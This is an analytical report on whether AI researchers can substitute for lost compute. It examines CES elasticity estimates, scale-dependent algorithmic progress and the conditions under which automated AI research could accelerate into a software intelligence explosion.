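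The fixed ratio also undermines the estimate of 2.58. Because research compute is set at a third of training compute, the estimate measures how training compute per employee changed with prices. Companies had other reasons to train bigger models, such as making better products, but the regression treats the whole increase as a response to cheaper compute.

It also undermines a test that Whitfill and Wu use to compare the models. They point out that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the price coefficient. This test requires independent data on research compute. Here the left-hand side is built from training compute, so adding training compute to the regression was likely to change the coefficient even if the raw-compute model were right.

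Later figures suggest the ratio was far off. By Denain and Wu's estimates, OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax spent roughly three to nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. Different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI's "training" budget may include many exploratory runs. A wrong ratio doesn't bias the estimates of *σ* if the true ratio stays the same over time, because each company's constant absorbs the error. But if companies devoted more compute to research relative to training as chips got cheaper, both estimates are too low.

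### Were companies really choosing the cheapest mix?

A reader of an early version posted online noticed another problem. OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 was about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in the data, worth roughly $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The authors replied that understating compute by the same proportion every year would leave *σ* unchanged, but agreed that the gap should reduce confidence in the estimates. But the proportion may well have changed. If companies published less about their models as compute got cheaper, the data would miss more of the recent growth, and the raw-compute estimate would be too low.

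Another reader doubted that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. This reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, the company should have been spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought the actual ratio was only about 0.28, a ninefold discrepancy. The authors replied with OpenAI's 2024 figures of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which reduce the discrepancy to a factor of about 3.5.

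There are ordinary reasons why a company might depart from the cheapest mix at market prices:

- A company that doubles its staff every year has to train and manage the newcomers, which can cost more than their wages.
- Employees receive much of their pay in shares, whose value has risen enormously.
- Large buyers of chips get discounts, and some compute comes through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic.
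- Companies may stockpile chips to serve customers, or to run AI researchers later.

The regression would have absorbed these effects if they had stayed constant, but most have probably grown along with the industry. The authors accepted that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias the estimate, and suggested controlling for the previous year's headcount. They also agreed that *σ* might change. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then stall.

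Spending shares also help estimate the compute weight, *α*, which equals compute's share of the research budget when a company chooses the cheapest mix. OpenAI's figures give an *α* of 0.59, while the reader's guesses about Anthropic's output imply about 0.29. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 finances is closer to the higher figure. Of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on serving customers, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, compute would have made up 59% of the research budget, though the compute figure includes final training runs and the staff figure may leave out pay in shares. As Cunningham and colleagues note, if companies misjudge what researchers and chips are worth, these shares show only what the companies believe.

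### Prices or a change in methods?

Even with better data on research compute, we couldn't use prices and quantities alone to separate the effect of relative prices from the effect of a shift in research methods. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher rises sixfold. A *σ* of 2.58 would explain the whole rise, but a *σ* of 0.7 would also fit if the price change raised compute per researcher by a factor of 1.6 and a shift to methods that need more compute raised it by a further factor of 3.7. AI researchers did move to more compute-intensive methods over the decade.

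This difficulty is well known in economics. In *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved that nobody can recover the elasticity from a history of output, inputs and marginal products alone. Oberfield and Raval explain that economists also need price changes unrelated to whether new technology favours one input over the other.

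In the CES function, we can represent such technology by letting the usefulness of a unit of compute, relative to a unit of labour, change over time. If *a* is that relative usefulness, the straight line becomes

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + (*σ* − 1) × ln *a* + constant

The raw-compute model assumes that *a* never changes. If *a* instead falls as training runs grow, so that *a* = 1/*T*, the extra term is (1 − *σ*) × ln *T* and the equation becomes the near-frontier one. So the two models differ only in what they assume about technical change, and the 1978 proof shows that we can't tell from data on prices and inputs which is right.

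Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would raise *a*. In an online discussion, the authors accepted that this would make the raw-compute estimate wrong, because they would have understated how fast compute was getting cheaper. For example, if *a* doubled each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the observed slope of 2.58 would imply a true *σ* of about 1.8 and a *ρ* of 0.44. Correcting for these software gains brings the estimate of *σ* closer to 1 but can't take it below 1. In the near-frontier model the gains cancel out, because they make training runs and experiments more efficient by the same proportion.

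Whitfill and Wu try to solve this problem with an instrument, a variable that affects the relative price but has no other influence on a company's mix of inputs. They use local wages for skilled workers, reasoning that wages in a city do not affect how AI research works. The results hardly change. However, local wages mostly rise over time, as do the size of training runs and much else in AI, and the regression does not remove changes common to all four companies in a given year. The estimate could therefore reflect a shift towards compute-heavy methods as well as the effect of wages. Oberfield and Raval could compare many plants in different places in the same year, but there are few AI companies and they buy similar chips at similar prices, so most of the useful variation is over time.

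### Measuring it better

Work from autumn 2026 still relies on the 2025 estimates. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labour. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate of *σ*. They would like AI companies to run an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would solve the identification problem because chance, rather than technology, would determine the mix. The experiment would be expensive, but using AI systems as the extra labour would make it cheaper.

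Their cheapest suggestion is a survey in which managers would estimate how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. In the CES function, the sign of *ρ* follows from the managers' answers. If the speed-up from doubling researchers times the speed-up from doubling compute equals the speed-up from doubling both, *ρ* is zero. If the product is larger, *ρ* is positive, and if it is smaller, *ρ* is negative.

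Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal much. With an *α* of 0.5, it would raise research effort by 47% if *ρ* is 0.61, by 41% if *ρ* is zero, and by 38% if *ρ* is −0.4. No manager could tell such small differences apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would work better, because research effort would then rise 4.6-fold, 3.2-fold or 2.4-fold, respectively.

Forethought's interviewees answered a more extreme version of this question in 2024. They guessed that 900 times the labour would produce a 2- to 20-fold speed-up. With an *α* of 0.5, and treating speed as research effort, those guesses correspond to a *ρ* between about −1 and −0.07. The guesses are rough, but they do not depend on an assumed ratio of research to training compute, and even the most optimistic implies a negative *ρ*.

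## Which compute is lost, and does it matter?

The calculations so far have treated a laboratory's compute as a single quantity. But a 90% loss can leave its research unaffected or cut it to a tenth, depending on whether the lost compute was used for experiments, for training runs or for running AI researchers.

### What a 90% cut does

In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, a laboratory can run *E* = *x* × *K*/*T* experiments, where *K* is research compute, *T* is training compute and *x* is the number of experiments that together use as much compute as one full-sized run. Suppose the largest run uses 1,000 units of compute, the laboratory has another 1,000 for research, and researchers can learn what they need from runs a hundredth of full size. Then *x* is 100, each experiment uses 10 units, and the laboratory can run 100 experiments.

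If the laboratory loses 90% of its research compute and nothing else, it can run only 10 experiments. The earlier figures for the extra labour needed to compensate then apply to experiments instead of chips.

If the laboratory loses 90% of its training compute as well, its largest run shrinks to 100 units. An experiment a hundredth of that size takes one unit, so the laboratory can still run 100 experiments. In this model, its research effort does not fall, and software progress continues at the old rate. But its AI models get worse. At the recent growth rate of frontier training compute, a training run one-tenth the size sets the laboratory back by about a year and a half.

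When AI systems do the research, a laboratory can also lose the chips that run them, which reduces its labour as well. The table compares these cases for a laboratory where AI systems supply all the labour, with *α* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.

| Uses that lose 90% of their compute | Experiments (from 100) | Labour left | Research effort left if raw compute matters | Research effort left if near-frontier experiments matter |
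|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 100% | 32% | 32% |
| Experiments and training | 100 | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Experiments and AI researchers | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 100 | 10% | 10% | 32% |

A laboratory that loses compute has some choice about which uses to cut. It could stop training new models for release and use those chips for experiments. This wouldn't help much at a company like OpenAI, where final training runs took only about a tenth of research and development compute in 2024. Ending those runs would make up for a loss of about 10%, but not 90%.

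In the near-frontier model, a government that capped the size of training runs but left research compute alone would speed up research, though on smaller AI models. Cutting *T* to a tenth with *K* unchanged would let the laboratory run ten times as many near-frontier experiments.

### When the researchers run on chips

Extra labour can make up for lost compute only if the labour survives the cut. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a laboratory keeps a fraction *k* of both its research compute and the compute that runs its AI researchers. Its research effort is then

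[*α* × (*kK*)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × (*kL*)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*) = [*k*^*ρ* × (*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*)]^(1/*ρ*) = *k* × *Y*

The result does not depend on the substitution parameter. A laboratory that loses 90% of both its labour and its compute keeps 10% of its research effort, whether the two are perfect substitutes or perfect complements, because neither is left in abundance to replace the other. The same holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, meaning one in which doubling both inputs doubles output.

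Moving chips between AI researchers and experiments doesn't help either. With constant returns, the best split between the two doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a laboratory that had the best split before the cut still has it afterwards.

People can fill some of the gap. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*(inf)/*c*

where *H* is human labour, *K*(inf) is the compute that runs AI researchers, *A* is software efficiency and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. This treats an AI researcher as a perfect replacement for a person. If people supplied a share *h* of the labour before the cut, and the laboratory needs *ℓ* times its old labour to restore its research effort, it must multiply its human staff by

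*m* = [*ℓ* − *k* × (1 − *h*)]/*h*

The next table gives this multiple for a 90% loss of both research compute and AI researchers, again with an *α* of 0.5.

| Share of labour from people before the cut | *ρ* = 0.61 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 10 | 81 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 20 | 160 |
| 10% | 24 | 99 | 810 |
| 1% | 240 | 990 | 8,100 |

Even with the favourable *ρ* of 0.61, a laboratory whose human researchers supply 1% of the labour would need 240 times as many of them to make up for the lost chips. So the more research AI systems do, the less a high elasticity of substitution protects a laboratory against a general loss of chips. It would still help if the loss spared the AI systems that do research, for example if the laboratory could rent chips to run finished models but not to train new ones.

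Companies are moving down this table. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what AI companies spend on this use of compute relative to researchers and experiments, so nobody outside the companies knows how far they have moved.

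Better software could also fill the gap. If each AI researcher needed a tenth as much compute to run, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips could run as many as before. But someone has to discover those improvements first, and if the speed of discovery is proportional to research effort, the search would begin at a tenth of its old pace.

### Can better software replace lost experiments?

In his analysis of compute bottlenecks for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Software progress would therefore increase both inputs to research, labor and experiments.

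But in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, these gains cancel out. In the example above, suppose software efficiency doubles and the laboratory still spends 1,000 units on its largest run. It gets a better model, but each experiment still needs a hundredth of that run, or 10 units, so it can still run only 100 experiments.

The cancellation depends on the laboratory using its efficiency gains to build more capable models. If it kept the capability of its largest model fixed instead, that model would need only 500 units of training compute, leaving 500 to spare. Each experiment would take 5 units, and the laboratory could run 200. After a cut in compute, a laboratory could restore its number of experiments this way, but its best model would not improve in the meantime.

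Freezing capability also weakens the claim that a negative *ρ* must eventually stop a software intelligence explosion. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of *ρ*, just as it halves when both inputs halve. Progress then accelerates if *λ*, the exponent on research effort, is greater than *β*, which measures how much harder ideas become to find. The AI systems would need less compute to run but would not become smarter, though the laboratory could later use its much larger AI workforce to develop smarter ones.

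For this to work, the same improvements must reduce the compute needed for both experiments and AI researchers. It is uncertain whether they would, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are trained models being run. An improvement that only speeds up the running of trained models would add labour without adding experiments.

Davidson also doubts that experiments have to be near the frontier. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute, which would raise *x*. A laboratory that lost 90% of its research compute could keep running 100 experiments if it learned as much from runs a thousandth of full size as it once did from runs a hundredth of full size.

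Davidson's other argument is historical. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate had held for ten years while training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64.

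This is good evidence against the extreme view that experiments and researchers work only in fixed proportions. It's weaker evidence about how well extra researchers can replace experiments. The leading companies own a growing part of the world's chips, and their research depends on their own ratio of research to training compute, which may not have fallen. The number of researchers also grew quickly, so they may have been making up for scarcer experiments at a rising cost. The steady progress may also be partly an illusion, if old discoveries became more valuable as training runs grew.

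### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The best evidence for that last possibility comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a project led by Hans Gundlach at MIT. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

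They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

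The team then trained LSTMs of various sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and transformers up to about 29 million. In the current version of the study, the transformer's advantage rises from 7.9-fold at low accuracy to 29-fold at higher accuracy. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, gave roughly the same proportional gain at every size.

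These curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extended to the compute of leading models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two scale-dependent changes: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold.

The exact totals are not very reliable. Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach's team changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that changes in slope contributed very little, but it relied on historical models. Later models tend to be both larger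 and better designed, which makes the effects of size and design hard to separate.

James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, thinks the study may even understate the effect. The study counts mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Tillman cites two other studies that put the gain at 7-fold for a run of 10²² operations and 20-fold for one of 10²⁰. Those two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward its successes.

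Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Tillman calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the progress at that fixed size came from the transformer. Tillman concludes that a cap on training runs would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates implied.

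### What small experiments can miss

Researchers can sometimes find a scale-dependent idea in small experiments. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient in the smallest comparisons, so a laboratory with few chips would probably still have noticed it. Gundlach's team detected the difference in slope with final experiments that took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, though they had the advantage of knowing which design to test.

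Researchers trying a new design must also get it to work. Suppose a clumsy first version wastes nine-tenths of its compute. At the smallest scale, an eightfold advantage would become a slight disadvantage, and the team might drop the idea. At the compute levels of 2017, where the study puts the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold, the clumsy version would still have a nearly eightfold advantage. Tillman similarly argues that with enough compute, researchers need less skill to recognise a good idea. A laboratory that loses compute therefore needs researchers who are more careful, as well as more of them, to make the same discovery.

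Extrapolation can also fail outright. The earlier rule for balancing model size against data was based partly on experiments that were too small, and it led developers to use too little data. The MIT team estimates that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scales. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The hardest ideas to find with few chips would be those that make small models worse but large models better. Even the most careful small test would not reveal their value unless researchers also understood why the results changed with scale.

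Scale-dependence also makes it more costly to lose research and training compute together. The near-frontier model predicts no loss of research effort in that case, but the same effort may produce less valuable discoveries if the best ideas need large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is the capability of a model, *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* start out equal and training compute falls tenfold, capability falls a hundredfold instead of the tenfold drop in the usual formula, *C* = *A* × *T*. Better algorithms then add nothing until compute recovers, however many researchers the laboratory hires.

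They also give a reason to doubt that things would turn out so badly. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Recent progress offers some support for this. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

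In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), Tillman and Davidson discussed what scale-dependence means for AI researchers with small experiment budgets, and the case for publishing the data held by AI companies that would settle such questions. The most useful data would show how often an idea's ranking in small tests matched its ranking at full size. A company that has tested thousands of ideas could calculate this from its records. The result would indicate how far researchers can shrink their experiments before they start choosing the wrong ideas.

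## Why does Peter Pedroni call the CES function inappropriate?

The economist Peter Pedroni's criticism is a single sentence, quoted in a footnote to an online essay about automated AI research with a fixed amount of compute: "I agree ... completely that the CES production function is not appropriate." The quotation follows a suggestion that forecasters look beyond CES, and the essay's author thanks Pedroni for a long conversation. The footnote gives none of Pedroni's reasons, and the ellipsis leaves out part of what he was agreeing with. The arguments below are therefore the essay author's, and Pedroni may have had others in mind.

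Pedroni has been a full professor at Williams College since 2010, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017). The college's page *Peter Pedroni* lists his fields as international money and macroeconomics, time-series econometrics and growth. He is best known for a statistical test of whether economic series from many countries keep a stable long-run relationship. He is well placed to judge a model of growth, but his one line of agreement is weak evidence without the reasoning behind it.

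The essay criticizes the CES function for being static. It calculates this month's research effort from this month's researchers and chips, and has no term for what earlier research discovered. But a software intelligence explosion depends on whether discoveries make the same researchers and chips more productive later. Even if Epoch AI is right to use a *ρ* of about −0.4, so that extra researchers can add little this month, that alone doesn't tell us how many experiments the same chips will be able to run next year.

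### How discoveries feed back into research

The author's alternative starts from the formula for software progress given earlier, which comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. The change is to multiply compute and labour by terms for how much past discoveries have raised the productivity of each. In this report's notation, with a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort, the law becomes

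rate of improvement in *A* = *δ* × [(*A*^*u* × *K*)^*α* × (*A*^*v* × *L*)^(1 − *α*)]^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *u* measures how strongly software improvements increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run on its chips. If *u* is 1, doubling the level of software lets the laboratory run twice as many experiments of a given kind. The exponent *v* measures how strongly software improvements increase the laboratory's research labor. In most fields *v* is close to zero, because a better variety of wheat, for example, does not make plant breeders think faster. In AI research *v* could be 1 or more, since better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips.

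Now hold the physical inputs *K* and *L* fixed. Dividing both sides by *A* and collecting its powers gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* × [*αu* + (1 − *α*)*v*] − *β*)

Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means that

*λ* × [*αu* + (1 − *α*)*v*] > *β*

The left-hand side is the boost that 1% better software gives to further research, and the right-hand side is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. The essay's author thinks the effect on researchers, *v*, is probably the most important unknown. Nobody has measured it, and no other field has a precedent for it.

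Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a version of this law in which better software multiplies AI researchers but doesn't reduce the compute experiments need, so *v* is 1 and *u* is 0. It estimates the boost divided by the drag at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. Acceleration is gentle near the median. With an *α* of 0.5 and a *λ* of 0.8, a ratio of 1.2 means that each doubling of software takes about 4.5% less time than the last. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, the eleventh would take 63% as long as the first. With a ratio of 0.8, the eleventh would take twice as long as the first.

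Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop without choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's results on many tests. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% better algorithms. They assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research effort eventually brings about 15% better algorithms. Progress would then accelerate by itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising.

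Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. So uncertainty about this rate can change the answer, separately from the choice of *ρ*.

The Jones-style law also has gaps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that when *A* measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in intelligence. The law also leaves out the time it takes for one AI system to produce its improved replacement. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, progress cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks towards zero. It cannot shrink that far if every round needs experiments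 that run for weeks. The minimum time may be longer at a laboratory short of chips, because its jobs wait longer in the queue.

### Making up for a tenfold cut over time

Suppose a laboratory could run 100 experiments a month and then loses 90% of its research compute. It can now run 10. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, such as training a model of a given capability, a tenfold gain in efficiency brings the number back to 100. (If experiments have to grow with the frontier, the gains cancel out, as they do in Whitfill and Wu's second model.)

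At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, that takes one year. At threefold a year, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the initial training of language models, it takes 2.1 years. Both figures assume that software keeps improving at its old pace, which is reasonable only if the laboratory can copy discoveries made elsewhere. A laboratory that has to make its own discoveries will be slower because it can no longer run most of its experiments.

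The size of the delay depends on the exponents. For example, a laboratory with a fixed number of human researchers has a *v* of 0. If *u* and *λ* are 1 and *α* and *β* are 0.5, the boost from experiments needing less compute exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the laboratory would progress at a steady rate without a cut. The cut multiplies that rate by the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32.

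| Software progress before the cut | Time to restore 100 experiments at the old pace | Time if the cut slows progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |

Even when the laboratory is running 100 experiments again, it progresses at only 32% of its old pace because it has used up the easier ideas. In the 3.2 years of the first row, its software would have become ten times as efficient, while the software of a rival that kept all its chips would have become more than a thousand times as efficient.

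Accumulated ideas therefore bring the laboratory back to its old number of experiments, but they don't make up for the loss, because it would have accumulated more ideas with its chips intact. Extra researchers could have kept it level with the rival. In this Cobb-Douglas example, it would have needed ten times as many researchers from the day of the cut onward. The static formula gives the same answer.

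### A CES function inside the Jones law

The essay's author accepts that the CES function and the Jones law can be used together. A CES function can calculate research effort in each period, and the Jones law can then turn that effort into software progress. Whitfill and Wu had already combined the two in a model where better software multiplies the number of AI researchers while research compute stays fixed. The table shows how this leads to the conditions for an explosion given earlier.

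| Substitution | Research effort as AI labour grows | Growth rate eventually proportional to | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* > 1 (*ρ* positive) | Rises in proportion to *A* | *A*^(*λ* − *β*) | *λ* > *β* |
| *σ* = 1 (*ρ* zero) | Rises as *A*^(1 − *α*) | *A*^((1 − *α*)*λ* − *β*) | (1 − *α*)*λ* > *β* |
| *σ* < 1 (*ρ* negative) | Approaches a ceiling | *A*^(−*β*) | *β* < 0 |

When *σ* is above 1, labour eventually contributes nearly all of the research effort, so fixed compute stops mattering and *α* drops out of the condition. When *σ* equals 1, compute keeps the same weight however scarce it becomes relative to labour, so research effort grows only 1 − *α* times as fast as labour. When *σ* is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so growth can keep accelerating only if *β* is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and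 Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

A positive *ρ* is therefore not enough for an explosion, since *λ* may still be smaller than *β*. The objection to relying on CES alone is correct on this point. But the table shows that *ρ* still matters under the dynamic law, because its sign determines which condition applies.

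The size of *ρ* also matters, because the conditions describe only what happens eventually. With a negative *ρ*, progress can speed up for a while before scarce compute slows it down. The next table shows how long the speed-up lasts if *α* starts at 0.5, *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.2. With those values, the boost is initially twice the drag, a ratio well above Forethought's median.

| *ρ* | Improvement in software before growth peaks | Peak growth rate, relative to the start |
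|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never peaks | No limit |
| −0.1 | 59,000-fold | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 243-fold | 1.7 |
| −0.4 | 16-fold | 1.3 |

A 243-fold improvement would be enormous, even though the growth rate never doubles along the way. With Forethought's median ratio of 1.2 and a *ρ* of −0.2, acceleration would end after about a fivefold improvement. Forethought also assumes that software has an upper limit, which these figures leave out. If that limit were close, acceleration would end sooner.

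### When experiments get cheaper too

Whitfill and Wu's conditions assume that better software produces more AI researchers but no more experiments. A reader of the early online version challenged this, and Whitfill worked out what happens when software improves both. In his extension, the efficiency of AI researchers and that of experiments each follow a Jones-style law, with the same *λ* but different values of *β*. If *σ* is below 1, the input that improves more slowly holds back research, so *λ* has to be larger than both values of *β*. If *σ* is above 1, research can rely on the faster-improving input, so *λ* has to exceed only the smaller value.

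For example, suppose *λ* is 0.6, and *β* is 0.4 for AI researchers and 0.8 for experiments. Progress explodes if the two inputs are substitutes and slows down if they are complements. It would explode in both cases if both values of *β* were 0.4, and in neither if both were 0.8. Whitfill concluded that substitutability decides the outcome only when one kind of efficiency has high enough returns and the other does not, and said this was an update to his views.

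This is a stronger argument for considering more than *ρ* than the general complaint that CES is static. But it works only if the compute needed per experiment can keep falling without a lower limit, so it fails if experiments must grow with frontier models. It also addresses only whether growth eventually explodes, and *ρ* still affects the speed of research before then.

Tadepalli also uses a CES function with an elasticity below 1 inside a law that can still explode. Better software in that model keeps shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do, so the scarce input becomes less necessary. The lower the elasticity, the faster this share has to shrink. Learning the exact elasticity would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. But that elasticity is between research tasks, not between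 labour and research compute, so the 2% figure can't show that *ρ* matters little when experiments are the bottleneck.

Discoveries also make *ρ* harder to measure, because they lower the cost of useful compute even when chip prices stay the same. When Whitfill re-estimated the raw-compute model assuming that software efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

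But Whitfill's equation corrects only the price of compute for these gains. It should also correct the quantity, because more efficient software gives a laboratory more useful compute per chip. The drop in the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89 implies that the corrected price ratio moved about 2.9 times as much as the original, with software accounting for the extra 1.9. Adding the same 1.9 to the quantity side gives an elasticity of (2.58 + 1.9)/2.9, or about 1.5, and a *ρ* of about 0.35. At that value and an *α* of 0.5, a laboratory that lost 90% of its compute would need about 3.5 times its labour to maintain its output. Allowing for software gains therefore gives no reason to think *ρ* is negative.

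### The laboratory still has to replace its chips now

The Jones law can't by itself determine how many researchers a laboratory should hire, given its existing software, after losing most of its chips. It also needs a function that combines labour and compute into research effort. The version of the law with fixed exponents assumes that this function is Cobb-Douglas, so replacing CES with that version would still make an assumption about substitution, namely that *ρ* is zero.

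Past discoveries matter for this decision because they change how scarce each input is when compute is cut. Suppose the two inputs start with equal weights, software makes one or both ten times as productive, and a laboratory then loses 90% of its compute. The table shows the labour it needs, as a multiple of what it had just before the cut.

| What became ten times as productive | *ρ* = 0.61 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 |
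|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, or both equally | 2.5 | 10 | 81 |
| Experiments only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers only | 1.3 | 10 | 480,000 |

In the second row, the laboratory has ten units of useful compute and one of labour before the cut, and one of each afterwards. Because the weights are equal, it can restore its old research effort by raising labour to ten units, whatever the value of *ρ*. In the third row, the laboratory already had many researchers relative to experiments, so adding more is almost no help if *ρ* is slightly negative. A laboratory whose AI researchers improve much faster than its experiments is moving towards this case.

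## Do the other objections to the CES form succeed?

A function other than the CES could describe how a laboratory combines researchers with compute after it loses chips. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged the CES function in an online exchange with Davidson, using the recent history of AI as his main evidence.

Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, or 100-million-fold, in the 13 years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. The number of people doing frontier research grew by only three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after allowing for the difficulty of dividing work among more people. If labour and compute were strong complements, this uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless, either in 2012 or now.

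The table shows what extra researchers could have achieved in 2012 if the two inputs matter equally today (*α* = 0.5) and compute per researcher has grown 10,000-fold since 2012.

| *ρ* | Gain from doubling researchers in 2012 | Maximum speed-up from unlimited researchers in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | no limit |
| −0.1 | 21% | 29-fold |
| −0.2 | 9% | 2.1-fold |
| −0.4 | 1.5% | 1.06-fold |

Greenblatt doubts that extra researchers were so useless in AlexNet's day. That counts heavily against a *ρ* of −0.4 and somewhat against −0.2.

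### Bob and the abacus

Greenblatt also imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a typical employee of an AI company. A forecaster there could pick a negative *ρ* and reach the absurd conclusion that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. In another world, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. The same reasoning implies, just as absurdly, that modern chips would speed up their research only about fourfold.

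However, the mistake in both worlds is in *α*, not *ρ*. The fourfold ceiling depends on labour and compute mattering equally at the starting point, which would be false for Bob. For a company with 4,000 researchers, an *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.4, the CES function implies that replacing all the researchers with Bob would cut research effort about 7,300-fold, so bringing them back would raise it by the same factor.

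Davidson replied, roughly, that nobody in Bob's world would pay for more chips, because Bob couldn't use the ones he had. Real companies pay high salaries for the best researchers, who keep asking for more compute, so neither input is close to worthless. This is a good reason to use roughly equal weights today, but it doesn't explain why two inputs that grew at such different rates would be in balance now. Greenblatt considers that balance an astonishing coincidence. If they had been in balance in 2012 instead, a *ρ* of −0.4 would imply that unlimited labour could speed up today's research more than 10,000-fold, not sixfold.

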